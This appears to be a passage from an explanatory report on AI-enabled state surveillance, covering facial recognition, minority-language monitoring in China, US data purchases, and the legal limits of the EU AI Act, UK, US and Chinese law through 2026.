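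Language was one of the remaining limits on surveillance, since a censor who reads only Chinese can't follow a conversation in Tibetan. *The party's AI* (2025), a report by the Australian think tank ASPI, examines how language models are changing this. ASPI researchers write in The Strategist's *‘AI safety’ needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* that the Chinese government funds models for Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages to monitor and control what people say online. The Human Rights Foundation, which worked with them, adds Mongolian and Korean, and says the models extend the state's monitoring to audio and video as well as text. Semafor's *China using AI for censorship and surveillance* (2025) quotes one of the report's authors as saying AI lets the party watch "more people, more closely, with less effort".

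China therefore probably covered more people's written messages in 2024 than Israel did. But most of this evidence concerns filtering, in which software blocks a message without an official necessarily learning who sent it. The minority-language models were still partly in development. None of these sources shows the state transcribing the phone calls of the whole Chinese population.

### Data for sale in the United States

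American agencies could learn a lot about people without intercepting anything, because they could buy the data. Phone apps and internet companies sell records to brokers, who resell them, and the government argued that it needed no warrant to buy what anyone could buy. In January 2024 Senator Ron Wyden published a letter in which the NSA confirmed that it bought records of internet traffic within the United States. These records show which computers exchanged data and when, but not what anyone wrote or said. The NSA said it did not buy location data from phones known to be in the country. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general had found in 2023 that immigration and border agencies had bought phone location data and broken privacy rules in doing so.

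This surveillance covered a very large population, but it was closer to following people than to hearing them. A location record can show that two phones were in the same café for an hour, but not what anyone said. Language models could make such records more revealing, since Goshen's example of a useful question was whether two people had ever met, and location data alone is often enough to answer that.

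## The laws passed by the end of 2024 and what they restrained

The European Union passed the broadest AI law of these years, but none of its bans applied in 2024. The EU AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021, came into force on 1 August 2024. According to KAN's *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024), the bans applied from 2 February 2025, and most of the other rules were due to follow on 2 August 2026. Police who used live facial recognition in public places in the EU at the end of 2024 would therefore not have broken the AI Act, though they might well have broken older privacy law.

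Enforcement also started slowly. The Commission published its guidelines on the bans two days after the bans took effect. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that these guidelines are not binding. The Act's rules on fines applied only from August 2025.

### What Article 5 bans

Article 5 of the text that the European Parliament and Council adopted contains the bans. The one most relevant to Smith's warning forbids police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in places open to the public. Remote biometric identification means identifying people at a distance by their bodies, typically by face, without their active involvement. Short delays still count as real time, so police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a few seconds. Stadiums and shopping centres count as public places even if they are privately owned.

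The European Parliament had wanted a complete ban, but gave it up in a three-day negotiation in December 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU*. The final text lets police use live identification where it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- finding missing people, or particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
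- finding someone suspected of a listed serious crime, such as murder or rape, that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Police can use the system for one of these purposes only if their country has passed its own law allowing it. Without such a law, the ban there has no exceptions. The police must assess the effect on people's rights and register the system in an EU database. They then need approval for each use from a judge or an independent administrative authority, which must limit the time, the area and the people sought to what is strictly necessary. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop and delete what they collected.

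Article 5 also bans AI systems that build face databases by copying pictures indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV, which is how Clearview AI built its collection. Another clause bans software that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The emotion ban does not cover police stations, so European police could run a test like the one the engineer described in Xinjiang without breaking it.

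### How it compares with Smith's rule

Smith's court-order rule covered only the tracking of a particular person, whereas the AI Act bars police from scanning a crowd at all except for one of the permitted purposes. That answers most of the ACLU's objection, but once a judge approves a search for one suspect, the cameras still scan everyone else. The Act is also stricter about emergencies, when Smith would have let police act without going to court. But it lets an administrative authority give approval, whereas Smith wanted a court to do it.

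The rules for searching recordings are much looser. Police need approval within 48 hours from a judicial or administrative authority, and the search must be linked to any crime, the threat of one or a missing person. They need no approval for the initial identification of a suspect from facts directly linked to the offence, a common reason for such searches. Smith's rule did not distinguish between live and recorded footage, so it could be stricter than the Act if police used recordings to follow someone for weeks.

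The rules on recordings did not apply in 2024 and still do not. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, six days before the original deadline. The surveillance bans in Article 5 kept their 2025 start date.

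The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European intelligence service could therefore run a call archive like Unit 8200's outside the Act.

Other laws govern how governments collect communications and data. On 25 May 2021, the day before *Panorama* aired, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* that states may use bulk interception if they have strong safeguards, including independent approval. In April 2024 the US Congress renewed Section 702 for two years. It allows the government to collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants. That month the House of Representatives also passed a bill to stop agencies buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate never voted on it.

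### Hungary tests the ban

In March 2025, weeks after the EU bans took effect, Hungary's parliament passed a law that let police ban Pride marches on the grounds of protecting children. The law passed within 24 hours and without public consultation. People who attended a banned march risked a fine of up to €500, according to eucrim's *Hungary*, and police could use facial recognition on anyone suspected of a petty offence, including attending such a march. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025), a human rights group, complained that the authorities could collect the fines as taxes and that people had no effective remedy.

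Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped create the AI Act, said its bans clearly covered live surveillance of Pride. Laura Caroli, who had negotiated on his behalf, agreed, according to heise online's *Pride parades*. But a Commission spokesperson said it depended on whether police used live or retrospective facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*.

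That distinction still let police film a march and search for the faces the next day, though attending a march is not one of the serious crimes that justify live recognition. The Act's rules on recordings did not yet apply, so the limits on such searches came from older law, mainly a 2016 EU directive that lets police process biometric data only where strictly necessary.

Police decisions were inconsistent. Police protected a small rainbow march on 17 May 2025 and banned another on 26 May, but Hungary's supreme court overturned the ban five days later, according to ILGA-Europe's *Hungary Assembly Act Timeline* (2026). Budapest Pride went ahead in June despite a police ban. By most estimates more than 100,000 people came, and police later said they would not fine attendees.

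At the end of September, three rights groups asked the Commission to take action against Hungary under the AI Act (ECNL, *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act*, 2025). The Commission already had a case against Hungary at the EU's highest court. But that case concerned the 2021 law behind the Pride bans, and was based on the EU's founding values and its rules on media and services (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025).

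In October 2026, after Viktor Orbán had left office, Hungarian MPs voted to remove the anti-LGBTQ+ provisions from his child protection law, according to Euronews' *Hungary MPs vote to cut anti-LGBTQ+ legislation from Orbán-era law* (2026). Bayer (2026) reports in *Kurswechsel in Ungarn* that human rights campaigners welcomed the vote but saw "decisive gaps". The facial recognition power covers all petty offences, so it does not depend on the ban on Pride. Hungary's courts and its change of government seem to have helped the marchers more than the AI Act did.

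### The United States

Washington State came closest to enacting Smith's rule. Its governor signed a facial recognition law in March 2020 that took effect in July 2021. State and local agencies need a warrant to follow someone with facial recognition or to identify people live, except in an emergency or when they have a court order to look for a missing person. The law goes further than Smith's 2018 proposal because it also covers live identification of people police are not tracking. Its sponsor, Senator Joe Nguyen, worked for Microsoft, and Smith praised the law.

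Congress passed no equivalent law, although members introduced bills for a federal moratorium on facial recognition from 2020 onwards. The Supreme Court has not extended its *Carpenter* ruling from phone location records to facial recognition. Some cities banned their own agencies from using the technology, starting with San Francisco in 2019.

Microsoft set some limits itself. In 2018 it promised not to deploy facial recognition where it believed the technology would threaten democratic freedoms. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Smith said the company would not sell the technology to American police departments until there was a national law "grounded in human rights". In May 2024 Microsoft barred American police from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition. These limits applied only to Microsoft, so police could still buy from its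 competitors.

### Britain

British police had no specific law on facial recognition to follow in 2024. Wilding and Boffey found that no act of Parliament mentioned it, although Parliament had long since set rules for DNA and fingerprints. The main limit came from a legal challenge by Ed Bridges, a Cardiff man, against South Wales Police after its cameras scanned him. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had acted unlawfully. Its officers had too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, and the force had not properly checked the software for bias.

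The court did not ban the technology, and police responded by writing clearer policies. The College of Policing advised forces to set the matching threshold "with care", but no law specified one. The Home Office's *Options assessment* described the oversight as a "patchwork" and listed bodies from the information regulator to the police inspectorate.

Scotland has had a biometrics statute since 2020 and a code of practice that its parliament approved in 2022, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Commissioner welcomes plan for strengthened legal framework around Live Facial Recognition*. Police there have not used live facial recognition. The Scottish government wants to be sure the technology is lawful before police start using it, according to Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (2026).

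The government said it would create a statutory framework and an independent oversight body for England and Wales in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on 4 November. The policing minister said the framework would be part of the forthcoming Police Reform Bill, according to Liberty's *Facial Recognition*. Liberty, the campaign group that represented Bridges, complained that the plan contained little detail. It wants the government to stop all use of facial recognition by public bodies until the law is in place.

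### China and the Council of Europe

China's privacy law, in force since November 2021, covers government bodies and therefore, on paper, the police. It allows cameras and identification equipment in public places only where public security requires them. This limits shops but does little to limit the police, whose job is public security. Government bodies can also use people's data without telling them if telling them would interfere with the bodies' duties.

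New facial recognition rules took effect in June 2025. They stop companies from making face scans the only way to prove identity when another method would work, and they ban facial recognition equipment in private spaces such as hotel rooms. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, was one of the two agencies that issued them. Neither the privacy law nor the new rules require police to get a court order before using facial recognition to track someone, so they protect people mainly from businesses.

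The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The EU, the United States, Britain and Israel signed on the first day. The treaty needed five ratifications to take effect and did not have them by the end of the year. It does not ban facial recognition, and countries do not have to apply it to national security.

### Did law make the difference?

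| Place | Law in force in 2024 | Practice in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Data protection and human rights law; no AI Act bans yet | Cameras at the Paris Olympics used AI to spot crowd surges and abandoned bags, but a French law barred facial recognition |
| England and Wales | Data protection and human rights law, the Bridges ruling, guidance | About 4.7 million live face scans |
| Scotland | Similar general law, plus a biometrics statute and code | No live facial recognition |
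| United States | No federal statute; a warrant law in Washington State; some city bans | Federal agencies searched for faces in investigations and bought personal data |
| China | Privacy law with wide exceptions | Intense surveillance in Xinjiang; extent elsewhere unclear |
| Moscow | Russian law; no longer under the European court | Facial recognition throughout the metro, also used against protesters |
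| West Bank | Israeli military rule | Interception of millions of calls a day |

AI laws restrained very little by the end of 2024, because hardly any were in force. Older privacy laws restrained more. In September 2024, for example, the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI €30.5 million for its face database, five months before the AI Act's ban on scraping applied. According to the AI Act's preamble, national data protection authorities had already prohibited some uses of remote biometric identification outside policing.

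Privacy law can't be the whole explanation, though. Britain inherited most of its data protection law from the EU, yet its police used live facial recognition on high streets. Scotland's statute doesn't ban the technology either, so the technology's absence there also reflects a political choice.

Courts seem to matter more than the wording of the law. Bridges sued a police force and won, and the force then had to change its policies. Glukhin won his case against Russia at the European Court of Human Rights, but only after Russia had left the court's jurisdiction. People in Xinjiang had little hope of an independent court hearing their cases.

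Cost also limits surveillance. British police had few vans, and Unit 8200 could not store calls on a mass scale until it had rented enough storage. There are too few places to compare to separate these causes properly, but courts that can restrain the government seem to protect people better than a law about AI.

### Was it difficult to catch up?

Smith said that without laws it would be "very difficult to catch up" with the technology. Microsoft had asked governments to start legislating in 2019. British police began facial recognition trials in 2016 and 2017, so any new statute will come at least a decade after the trials began. According to Statewatch, the Home Office said in January 2026, before announcing its plans for the law, that it would pay for 40 more vans, bringing the total to 50. By the time a statute passes, police forces will have equipment, trained staff and arrests to defend.

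This fits Smith's prediction, but it doesn't show that catching up was difficult, because Parliament had not tried to. Ministers wanted police to use the technology. The Home Office says the new framework will provide safeguards but also support the "adoption" of new surveillance tools, so the law may mostly authorise what police already do.

The AI Act offers better evidence for Smith's warning. Its rules are strictest for live recognition, which few European police forces used. The rules for searching recordings, which many forces already relied on, are looser and take effect later. Legislators may have found it easier to ban a tool police did not yet depend on. They also treated live recognition more strictly because, as the preamble explains, it affects everyone present and leaves little time to correct mistakes.

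Clearview's case shows how hard it can be to undo data collection. The company already had its data when European regulators began to fine it, and it called the Dutch decision unenforceable. Laws can also be reversed. Virginia largely barred local police from using facial recognition in 2021 and allowed it again, with conditions, the next year.

### Smith in 2026

Smith's recent statements about regulation have mostly concerned other dangers. In February 2026 he told a summit in India that AI companies did not need laws to do the right thing in areas such as child safety (Hersey, 2026, *Microsoft president says AI firms know the right thing to do*). In July he complained that the United States had "regulation without transparent or complete rules" (Nolan, 2026, *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy*). The government had just used export controls to force the AI company Anthropic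 to withdraw two models over a cybersecurity risk.

Smith returned to the BBC in October 2026 and said in a podcast interview, "Right now, your washing machine is subject to more safety rules than AI," according to Constantin (2026), in *Milk is more regulated than AI, Microsoft’s Brad Smith tells the BBC*. He called for an emergency brake on AI that controls critical infrastructure, a legal duty to tell victims when an AI agent breaks into their systems, and government checks on the most advanced models before release. These proposals concerned product safety more than surveillance. A facial recognition system could comply with all of them and still be used to track people through a city.
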